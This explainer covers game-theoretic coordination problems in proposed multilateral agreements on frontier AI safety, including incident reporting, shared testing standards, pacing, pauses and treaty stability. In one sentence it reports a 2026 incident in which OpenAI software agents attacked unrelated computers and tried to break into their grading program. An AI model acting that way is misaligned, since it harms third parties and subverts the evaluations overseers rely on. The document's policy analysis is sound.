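# Coordination problems in multilateral agreements on frontier AI safety

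## What would an agreement on frontier AI safety ask of its parties?

A multilateral agreement on frontier AI safety is a commitment among several states, or several companies, to limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Most such agreements exist only as proposals. Their supporters fear that criminals or governments will use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that developers will lose control of systems they do not understand well enough. A company or country that takes more care on its own may fall behind rivals that take less, so the proposals call for several parties to act together. Economists and political scientists have long studied such situations, which they call collective-action problems, and distinguish several ways agreements fail.

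### Who builds frontier AI, and who could restrain it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or models, at a given time. These models can write software, do research and carry out long tasks on their own. Developers make a model by training it, a long computation that adjusts the model to fit huge amounts of data. The largest training runs need so many specialised chips that only a handful of companies can pay for them. The best known are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their main foreign competitors are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A wider group of companies has made some form of safety commitment. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including the chipmaker Nvidia and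 the South Korean internet company Naver.

States can restrain these companies by law if they operate in their territory. They can also restrict the supply of chips, as the United States does by limiting exports to China. Few states have much power of either kind. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, gives rough figures for shares of the world's AI computing capacity: 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union.

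Like most countries, Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Its government's AI Security Institute tests new models before release, but only because the developers have volunteered access. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until an American review was finished. The institute later got access to the latest generation, including a version of Google's Gemini 4.

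### Four kinds of commitment

At a minimum, parties could promise to tell one another when something has gone badly wrong. They might report incidents like one in 2026, when a swarm of software agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to break into the program that was grading it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called the economic damage minimal but warned that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic harm. Anthropic has had milder incidents itself.

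A state that promised to notify others of AI incidents would have to define an incident, make its companies report incidents to an office, and pass the news on while it was still useful. It would give up some secrecy, but nobody would have to slow AI development. A report embarrasses the developer, and it may show a rival what the newest models can do or where a country's defences are weak.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, but the official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) say little more about it. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô noted in *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* (2026) that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. President Trump made clear at the same time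 that he did not want to share American advances in AI with China. A government can report incidents without agreeing to share its advances, but a detailed incident report may reveal some of them.

Common testing methods and safety standards would require more of the parties. They would run the same tests on their models before release, for example to check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and would agree on which results are too dangerous and what safeguards those results require. Each company now decides this for itself. Nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, according to The Korea Times, but they share no benchmark, so the same model could exceed one company's threshold but not another's.

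Standards can also govern how a company runs itself. In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* listed the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. Amodei has proposed closer outside checking, in which evaluators work inside the company with offices, access badges and company laptops.

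A company under common standards has to delay each release and let outsiders see some of its trade secrets. If the standards are enforced, it also can't release a model that fails. A state may have to open its companies' models to foreign examiners, which could be the harder concession. Some standards require much less of the parties because they forbid a use that no party much wants. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is the easiest global agreement on Amodei's list, according to DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility*. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

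Pacing means agreed limits on how fast AI capabilities advance, without a full stop. Under Amodei's version, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. One form of pacing is a waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building better AI models. Anthropic has adopted a short waiting period on its own. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

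How much a waiting period slows development depends on how often new models arrive. If a developer finishes one every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves the newest model 76 days to help build its successor. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is hopelessly short, and compares Anthropic to a driver near a precipice in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the takeoff of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

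Pacing could also depend on a trigger. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of a report by the American think tank IFP, proposes that governments first specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies would carry on as usual until they passed that point, and would then face incentives to shift their resources.

Whatever form pacing takes, a company that accepts it gives up part of its commercial lead or part of its chance to catch up, and a state gives up some of its advantage over other states. Amodei argues that the strategic loss is small if everyone goes from extremely fast to merely fast, and compares this to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with its deterrent. His argument holds only if the other side slows down too.

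A pause is an agreed stop to specified AI development, for a period or until a condition is met. The parties would have to define what must stop, which might be all training above a set amount of computation or only research in which AI builds AI. They would also have to halt projects already under way, keep companies and armies from resuming in secret, and settle who decides when work can start again. Under some proposals, the pause would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build smarter-than-human AI safely, which could take decades.

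During a pause, every party forgoes the income, medical advances and military uses that new models would have brought. The burden is uneven because a leader keeps its lead but cannot extend it, while a party that is behind gives up the chance to overtake, unless the terms let it reach the frontier before pausing. Opinion in the United States is sharply divided on whether a pause is worth these losses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants Congress to pause advanced development "with urgency", as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

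### How to read a payoff table

Whether a party will accept any of these sacrifices depends on what it expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent choices, uses a payoff table to show the possibilities. An everyday example is enough to show how to read one.

Ruth and Sam want to spend the afternoon together, at the cinema or in the park. Each has to set out before hearing where the other is going. Sam likes the park better but mostly wants company. Ruth has hay fever. In each cell of the table, the first number is Ruth's payoff and the second is Sam's. A payoff measures how much a person likes an outcome, everything considered.

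| | Sam goes to the cinema | Sam goes to the park |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth goes to the cinema** | 4, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Ruth goes to the park** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

A player's best reply is the choice that gives that player the most, given what the other does. We can find Ruth's by comparing the first numbers in each column. If Sam goes to the cinema, Ruth gets 4 by going there and 0 by going to the park. If Sam goes to the park, Ruth gets 3 at the cinema and 2 at the park. The cinema is her best reply either way, so it is her dominant choice, meaning the best reply to everything the other player might do. Sam has no dominant choice, because comparing the second numbers in each row shows that he does best by going wherever Ruth goes.

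An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Here the only equilibrium is for both to go to the cinema. Sam would much prefer that both go to the park, but that isn't an equilibrium, because Ruth could get 3 instead of 2 by switching to the cinema.

If the pollen clears and nothing else changes, an afternoon in the park with Sam is worth 5 to Ruth. Both going to the park is now an equilibrium, and they both prefer it to going to the cinema together. But both going to the cinema is still an equilibrium, because each does best to go there if they expect the other to. They can end up at the film, which neither prefers, only because of what each expects of the other.

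In game-theory models of AI agreements, the players are states or companies, and they usually choose between holding back and racing. Real negotiations have more players and more choices, and the payoffs have to be estimated. Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is about what those payoffs are.

### Three diagnoses

*Missing coordination* occurs when the parties could reach an outcome that they all prefer and that would hold once reached, but do not reach it because of what they expect of one another. For example, two AI companies might each be willing to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next, provided the other waits too. If each doubts that the other will wait, neither does.

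*Missing capability* means that a party lacks the technical, legal or administrative means to define, carry out or check what the parties agree to. Two governments might both want a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and trust each other's intentions, but have no way to measure the speed. From outside, a data centre training its own successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes, as *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express put it.

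A party has an *incentive problem* when it would break or refuse the agreement even if it were sure that all the others would keep it. Ruth has this problem while she has hay fever, because she won't go to the park whatever Sam promises. A government would have it if it believed that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI would dominate the rest for good, because a rival's restraint would only make the race easier to win. President Trump talked this way when he signed the accord, saying, according to IANS, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." But a speech is weak evidence of what a government would do if its rival really offered to stop.

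More than one diagnosis can be right at once, and people close to the matter often conflate them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and adds that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately. The lack of tools is a problem of missing capability. The pressure is harder to classify, because companies that would gladly match a rival's restraint feel it, and so do companies that would take advantage of that restraint.

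By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up their incident channel, and the six companies in the White House accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped the G20 countries would agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, a plan announced in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. No state had bound itself to pacing or a pause.

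## Which game are the parties playing?

Suppose two rivals must each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back, and the benefits at stake are worth 10 in all. If both hold back, they get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both race, neither has an edge, so each can expect 5. But racing may end in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The chance of disaster is q if one rival races and p if both do. A lone racer therefore expects 8(1 − q) and its rival 2(1 − q). If both race, each expects 5(1 − p).

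The rivals' payoffs now depend on q and p. Each row of the table gives the payoffs to either rival for one pair of values. In the last row, the payoff from joint racing is 6(1 − p), for a reason explained below.

| Game | q | p | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Chicken | 0.2 | 0.7 | 5 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
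| Stag hunt | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Restraint is dominant | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 5.4 |

### Five games from one example

When racing is fairly safe, a rival whose opponent holds back gets a payoff of 7.2 by racing and 5 by holding back. If the opponent races, it gets 4 by racing and 1.8 by holding back. Each rival does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4, when they could have had 5 by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a rival that fully believes the other's promise to hold back still gets more by racing.

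Chicken arises when two racers are much more dangerous than one. Racing is still the best reply to restraint, but restraint is now the best reply to racing, with a payoff of 1.6 against 1.5. The game is named after drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In both equilibria one rival races and the other holds back, so each has a motive to look reckless. If both race, the probability of disaster is 70 percent.

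In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but each can catch only a hare alone. Here, a lone racer runs enough risk that it gets 4.8, slightly less than the 5 it would get from joint restraint. Both holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both racing, because a party whose rival races gets 2.5 by racing and 1.2 by holding back. If p then rises to 0.8, racing against a racer yields only 1, less than the 1.2 from holding back. Each party therefore holds back whatever the other does, so they need no agreement.

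Two comparisons determine which of these four games the rivals are playing. Restraint is the best reply to restraint when 8(1 − q) is less than 5, or when q is above 0.375. Racing is the best reply to racing when 5(1 − p) is more than 2(1 − q), or when p is below 0.6 + 0.4q. Whether there is an incentive problem depends only on the best reply to restraint, and so, in this example, only on q. The danger of an all-out race, p, affects only what a party does when it expects its rival to race. Evidence that a race between two countries would be terrible is therefore not enough to show that either would keep a promise to stay out of one.

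The figure of 0.375 assumes that disaster has a payoff of zero, only a little worse than being left behind. If disaster instead has a payoff of −20 for each rival, a lone racer expects 8(1 − q) − 20q, and racing alone is no longer tempting once q exceeds about 0.11.

Deadlock requires a further change. Perhaps racing brings medicines and economic growth so much sooner that two racers who avoid disaster get 6 each. With p at 0.1, joint racing is then worth 5.4 to each rival and joint restraint only 5, so agreeing to restraint would leave both worse off. If p rises above one in six, joint racing is worth less than 5 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The rivals race in both games, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would welcome an enforceable treaty.

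The example assumes that "holding back" has a definite meaning and that each rival can do it, so none of these payoffs account for a rival that lacks the capability.

### How much confidence restraint requires

In the stag hunt, each rival wants to hold back if the other will. Let r be the probability that one rival assigns to the other holding back. Its expected payoff is 5r + 1.2(1 − r) from holding back and 4.8r + 2.5(1 − r) from racing. These are equal when 0.2r = 1.3(1 − r), which gives an r of about 87 percent. A rival that is only 80 percent sure the other will hold back should therefore race, for an expected payoff of 4.34 instead of 4.24.

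The confidence needed for restraint is high, even though joint restraint is worth twice as much as joint racing, because a rival that holds back gains only 0.2 over racing if the other side also holds back and loses 1.3 if the other side races. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if, roughly speaking, players choose it when they think the other is equally likely to do either thing. At even odds, racing is worth 3.65 and holding back 3.1, so joint racing is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, that is true whenever the confidence needed for restraint is above 50 percent.

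Several changes would make restraint less risky. If q were 0.5 instead of 0.4, racing alone would have a lower payoff, and 60 percent confidence would be enough to justify restraint. The same confidence would be enough if p were 0.7 instead of 0.5, because a betrayed rival would then lose less by not having raced, or if a betrayed rival could catch up fast enough to get 2.2 instead of 1.2.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

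In the 1980s, political scientists worked out what the different games mean for international regimes, the rules and institutions through which states manage shared issues. As Fearon (1998) recounts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Arthur Stein distinguished collaboration problems, which resemble the prisoner's dilemma, from coordination problems. Stein classed the Cold War's strategic arms talks and the International Coffee Agreement as collaboration, and radio and air traffic conventions as coordination. A country may gain a good deal by secretly building more missiles, but a pilot gains nothing by secretly ignoring air traffic rules. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to the habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation.

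Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, concluded that institutions with many members suit coordination problems well and collaboration problems badly. Martin's scheme also includes assurance problems, which are stag hunts, and suasion problems, in which one state would do its part regardless and another takes advantage of that.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
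| Collaboration | Each party gains by cheating on the others | Monitoring, and penalties larger than the gain |
| Coordination | The parties favour different arrangements, or can't tell which one the others will pick | A way to settle on one; little policing afterwards |
| Assurance | Each would cooperate but doubts the others | Information about one another's intentions and conduct |
| Suasion | One party cooperates anyway and another exploits it | Rewards or threats, often in some other area of policy |

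Some remedies replace one problem with another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a party gains 2.2 by breaking the agreement and racing alone. Suppose a treaty imposes a penalty of 2.3 on a party that races while the other holds back. Racing alone then yields 4.9, slightly less than mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. But the game is now a stag hunt, and each party needs to be 96 percent sure that the other will hold back before restraint is the better choice. A penalty that only just exceeds the gain from cheating therefore leaves the parties with a severe assurance problem.

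Suasion arises when the rivals' payoffs differ. Suppose one government thinks q is 0.4 and p is 0.8, so it holds back whatever its rival does, while the rival thinks q is 0.1 and p is 0.2, so it races whatever the first government does. By its own estimate, the cautious government gets 1.2. It has good reason to resent this, but it would get only 1 by racing too, so it can't credibly threaten to race. It has to offer something its rival wants or threaten to withhold something, such as advanced chips.

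### Quarrels over which agreement to make

Parties that all want an agreement may still disagree about which one. For example, two governments, East and West, would both gain from a common set of safety tests for AI models, but each prefers its own tests because its companies already know how to pass them. The payoffs below are for one year, with East's listed first.

| | West uses East's tests | West uses West's tests |
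|---|---|---|
| **East uses East's tests** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **East uses West's tests** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Game theorists call this battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainment. Either set of tests is an equilibrium if both governments use it, and both would prefer either set to having no common tests. Stephen Krasner, whose argument Fearon summarises, thought that quarrels like this were more common in international politics than problems of cheating.

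Fearon thinks states usually face both, one after the other. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, so states first have to bargain over the terms. Then they have to enforce what they agreed, which is often a prisoner's dilemma. If states expect to deal with one another for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce because they can punish cheating later. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with them for a long time. Fearon suggests that this helps explain the arms competition of the early Cold War.

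The testing example shows how strong this effect can be. If West accepts East's tests at once, it gets 2 a year. If it refuses, it gets 1 a year until East gives in and 4 a year after that. If the tests will be used for three years, West gains by holding out as long as East gives in within less than two years. If they will be used for fifteen, it gains as long as East gives in within less than ten. East can do the same calculation, and if each expects the other to give in, they may go for years without common tests.

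Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* applies the same game to AI developers who need to make their systems compatible so that the systems avoid costly conflicts with one another. If one developer is clearly ahead and commits first, the other does best to follow. In a close race, each may commit before seeing what the other has done. The article also argues that developers have less to quarrel about when they can't tell which arrangement will favour them. By that reasoning, governments should agree on common tests before their companies have invested in different ones.

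A pause would involve the same kind of bargaining, over whether a party that is behind may catch up first. Both sides might prefer either kind of pause to a race and still fail to agree on which kind to adopt.

### Where researchers have placed AI

Fearon's more basic objection to sorting real problems into games was that the theory doesn't show what states want. Analysts therefore spend most of their effort arguing about states' preferences, and the choice of game follows from those. The literature on AI races supports his point, since fairly similar models lead to different games, in each case because of one or two assumed payoffs.

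*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

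Two countries at the baseline pace each expect 0.5A + 0.5B, and a country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. A country therefore gains by accelerating alone if c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, the game is a stag hunt. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.2, the threshold is c = 2.4. The model can produce either game, despite the report's title, and the report gives no value for c.

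They also assume that one accelerating country is enough to bring about all of c. Once one country accelerates, the other adds no danger by joining in, so it always does. Chicken and dominant restraint therefore never arise under their assumptions, nor would they in the example above if p were equal to q. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. In their stag hunt, the confidence a country needs in its rival is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. With the same numbers, that is 80 percent when c is 3, and it falls to 50 percent only when c is 4.8.

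Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, started with a prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs they thought advocates of racing had in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. They then changed three of the payoffs, which turned the game into a stag hunt. They cut joint racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes war and loss of control more likely. They cut racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain the power to dominate everyone else. For instance, rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Finally, they raised joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the remaining dangers.

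Much of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper is about the catastrophic risks of racing, but the cut they base on those risks leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, because it only lowers the payoff of racing alone to equal that of joint restraint. Raising the payoff of joint restraint to 5 produces the stag hunt, and would have done so without either of the other changes. This is the weakest step, because the extra 2 comes from things like shared safety research and agreed checks, which the parties would have only if they had already managed to cooperate. Two rivals that merely happened to hold back would not get it. The final numbers also imply that a party needs only 33 percent confidence that its rival will hold back, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into anything except the order of the payoffs. That order is enough to identify the game, but the confidence a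 party needs depends on how far apart the payoffs are.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing also gives states reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, the paper argues, rivals might attack the project before it is finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's army would also be a disaster if its makers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow the government at home. The paper concludes that states would race only if they expected others to.

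Katzke and Futerman assign payoffs of 10 to joint restraint and 1 to joint racing. Their printed table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint dominant. Swapping those two numbers gives the stag hunt that their text describes, and a state then needs to be only 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. But they also discuss a case in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. They say that a state that cares only about survival would go ahead in that case. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be quite imperfect and still support an agreement, which is plausible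 with the numbers in the table but not with those in their American case.

Their stag hunt also depends on states putting survival above everything else. A state that wanted dominance for its own sake might prefer winning alone to joint restraint, and would then have an incentive problem.

The strongest objection to all such arguments is that losing the race would be intolerable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks any treaty would be unstable because a party that broke out of it could gain a permanent lead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, addresses this worry with a model in which the payoff is zero if nobody builds superintelligence, and a lone builder either wins or loses control. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than nobody building once the chance of losing control passes 10 percent.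 That threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival.

So fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the confidence each party needs in the other's restraint. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 percent. If losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, a party should hold back once it is 44 percent sure the other will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71 percent sure. Aschenbrenner's worry is therefore a reason to demand better evidence of a rival's restraint, even if the game is a stag hunt.

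The most detailed of these models allows one state to be ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Losing control does everyone harm of size C. A state that races gains speed but has a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins. Depending on C and the size of the lead, both states pause, both race, either of those outcomes is stable, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The last case, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", matches Martin's suasion problem.

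In their formulas, the game depends heavily on C, the harm from a disaster divided by the value of a safe win. If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each state pauses whatever the other does. If instead the leader would win 90 percent of the time when both pause, and C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as evidence that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, but polls are weak evidence of the payoffs on which a government would act.

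The payoff for joint restraint matters just as much in their model. When both states "pause", one of them still goes on to win, with no risk of disaster. This is closer to very successful pacing than to a pause. A moratorium that kept superintelligence from being built for decades would offer no such prize, so states might start to prefer it at a quite different value of C.

### When the parties disagree about the danger

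In the RAND model, both countries have the same view of the risks and benefits, and Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of disaster as known to both states. Both papers leave differing beliefs to later work. But nobody can measure q or p, and the people whose estimates matter most disagree on them. According to the forum post, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power.

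Suppose one rival believes that q is 0.4 and p is 0.5, while the other believes that q is 0.1 and p is 0.2. The first, more worried rival is in a stag hunt and would match the other's restraint. The second, more confident rival is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever it expects the other to do. Once the worried rival realises this, it races too. Better assurances would not help, because the confident rival would race even if it were sure the other would hold back. It would stop only if it raised its estimate of the danger or faced a penalty for racing.

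A disagreement about q matters more when it changes what a government would do. With the payoffs in the opening example, two governments that put q at 10 and 30 percent would both race against a rival that held back. If they put it at 35 and 40 percent, their estimates would be closer, but only the government at 40 percent would keep a bargain that it trusted the other to keep.

Governments may also want different things from AI. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States cares more about building the most advanced models, and China more about spreading them through its economy. If so, China has less to gain from being first. Suppose A − B in the RAND model is 8 for the United States but only 3 for China, with x still at 0.2 and c at 2. Accelerating alone would gain China 0.9 in expected benefits, which is less than the cost. China would therefore keep to the baseline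 if it were sure the United States would too. The United States would gain 2.4, which is more than the cost, so it would accelerate.

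## Whose participation does each kind of agreement need?

Most proposals for agreements on frontier AI involve more than two parties. Some cover a handful of companies, and others cover all 193 members of the United Nations. The more parties there are, the easier it is for each to leave the work to the rest. How much this matters depends on the work, because one party can remove some dangers alone, while other dangers remain until every party acts.

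### Why large groups do less for themselves

The classic account is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which deals with public goods. These benefit everyone, whether or not they helped pay, and don't run out as more people enjoy them. Suppose an AI safety research project would cost 10 and bring total benefits of 60. If sixty countries share the benefits equally, each gains 1, so none will pay for the project alone, although it is worth six times its cost. If one country's share were 12, it would pay for the whole project and the others would get it free. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Small groups tend to do better than large ones because each member's share is larger, and because the others notice when someone stops contributing.

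Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect the capacity to respond to one together. A company that builds this capacity bears the cost itself, while the whole industry shares the benefit.

Great powers might supply some AI safety without anyone's help, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They could do so by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. But if they act separately, they may also provoke one another to race.

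### How efforts combine

Olson's arithmetic is simplest when everyone's contributions are added together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that this often isn't the case, because in some tasks only the smallest contribution counts and in others only the largest. The economists Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett applied the idea to global problems, and Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) also covers mutual restraint and common standards.

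| Kind of task | What decides the result | Example in AI safety | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of what everyone does | Searching new models for dangerous abilities | Enough parties to do the work, but no particular one |
| Weakest link | The party that does least | Keeping dangerous models from thieves | Everyone who has such a model |
| Single best effort | The party that does most | Finding and publishing an alignment method | One capable party |
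| Mutual restraint | Whether anyone does the forbidden thing | Pausing the training of larger models | Everyone able to train one |
| Common standards | Whether enough parties choose the same one | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A few large parties, which others then follow |

Testing models for dangerous abilities is prone to ordinary free riding, but rivalry need not prevent cooperation on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists risk evaluations among the work that rivals can share without giving up much competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety.

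Preventing the theft of a model means protecting its weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Suppose five companies have models that could help someone design a pathogen. Four of them guard the weights against foreign intelligence services, and the fifth guards only against ordinary criminals. An intelligence service will steal from the fifth, and the other four will have gained little from their extra spending. But a company that cuts its own security also exposes itself, which gives it less reason to free ride. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that free riding was lowest in weakest-link tasks and highest in best-shot tasks. That result is less reassuring if the company with the weakest security would lose little from a theft that endangers everyone else.

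If the fifth company can't afford good security or can't find the staff, penalties will only make it poorer. The other four would do better to pay for the guards and lend it engineers. The same goes for a government that wants to oversee AI development on its territory but has nobody who knows how. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, gives the example of polio, which threatens every country until all have eliminated it, so rich countries have a selfish reason to help poor ones. Pressure makes sense against a party that could do its share and won't, but such a party may claim it lacks the money to avoid the pressure.

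Only one party needs to discover an alignment method, meaning a way to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, but each government may wait for another to pay for the search. Blomquist and colleagues also describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety work often makes models more capable. A company would then have a strong commercial reason to look for the method but a weak one to share it. Even a published method would protect people only from the developers that used it. If it were slow or expensive to apply, rivals might each be tempted to skip it, and its use would depend on mutual restraint.

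Mutual restraint is like a weakest-link task because one party can spoil the result, but here that party may gain by doing so. It also requires fewer participants than the polio campaign, because countries that can't train a frontier model don't need to promise restraint.

### A treaty that enforces itself

A government can make free riders within its country contribute, but no authority can do the same to countries. According to FAO, the United Nations' food agency, a country may take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to appear or accept the punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members do better by staying in than by leaving.

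Barrett (1998) calculated how many members such a treaty can keep in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. Suppose there are ten countries. Each country that holds back loses 2.5 but gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1 each. No country holds back alone, because it would lose 2.5 to gain 1. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

The treaty's members choose together what to do, and the other countries choose separately. Two members would each get 2 − 2.5, or −0.5, from holding back, so they don't. Three members would each get 0.5, so they do. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop holding back and the one that left gets 0 instead of 0.5, so none of them wants to leave. A fourth country would get 4 − 2.5, or 1.5, by joining, but it already gets 3 by staying out, so no other country wants to join. The treaty therefore has three members, and this would be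 true even if there were two hundred countries.

Each outsider gets six times as much as a member, so every country would like the others to form the treaty. In this example, countries face a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to hold back and a game of chicken when deciding whether to join.

The members stay only because the treaty would collapse if one of them left. When restraint is more valuable, a smaller group will carry on after a member leaves, so the threat of collapse no longer keeps members in. With the cost still at 2.5, the treaty among ten countries changes as follows.

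| Benefit to each country when one holds back | Stable number of members | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 2 | 35 | 175 |

Treaties therefore secure nearly all of the possible gain when that gain is small, but only a fifth of it when it is largest. Barrett drew the same conclusion from the general formula, in which the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit.

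Real treaties are larger than this. International environmental agreements average 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. One reason may be that many of them ask for little. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows that shallow agreements can attract more members than deep ones, and that a coalition may also grow if it can choose how long its agreement lasts. When too few countries join, the members may sign only a short agreement and hope that more join next time. Countries invest less in clean technology under short agreements, because those that have invested get stricter limits in the next round. A country that stays out therefore benefits less from the others' efforts, so it has more reason to join.

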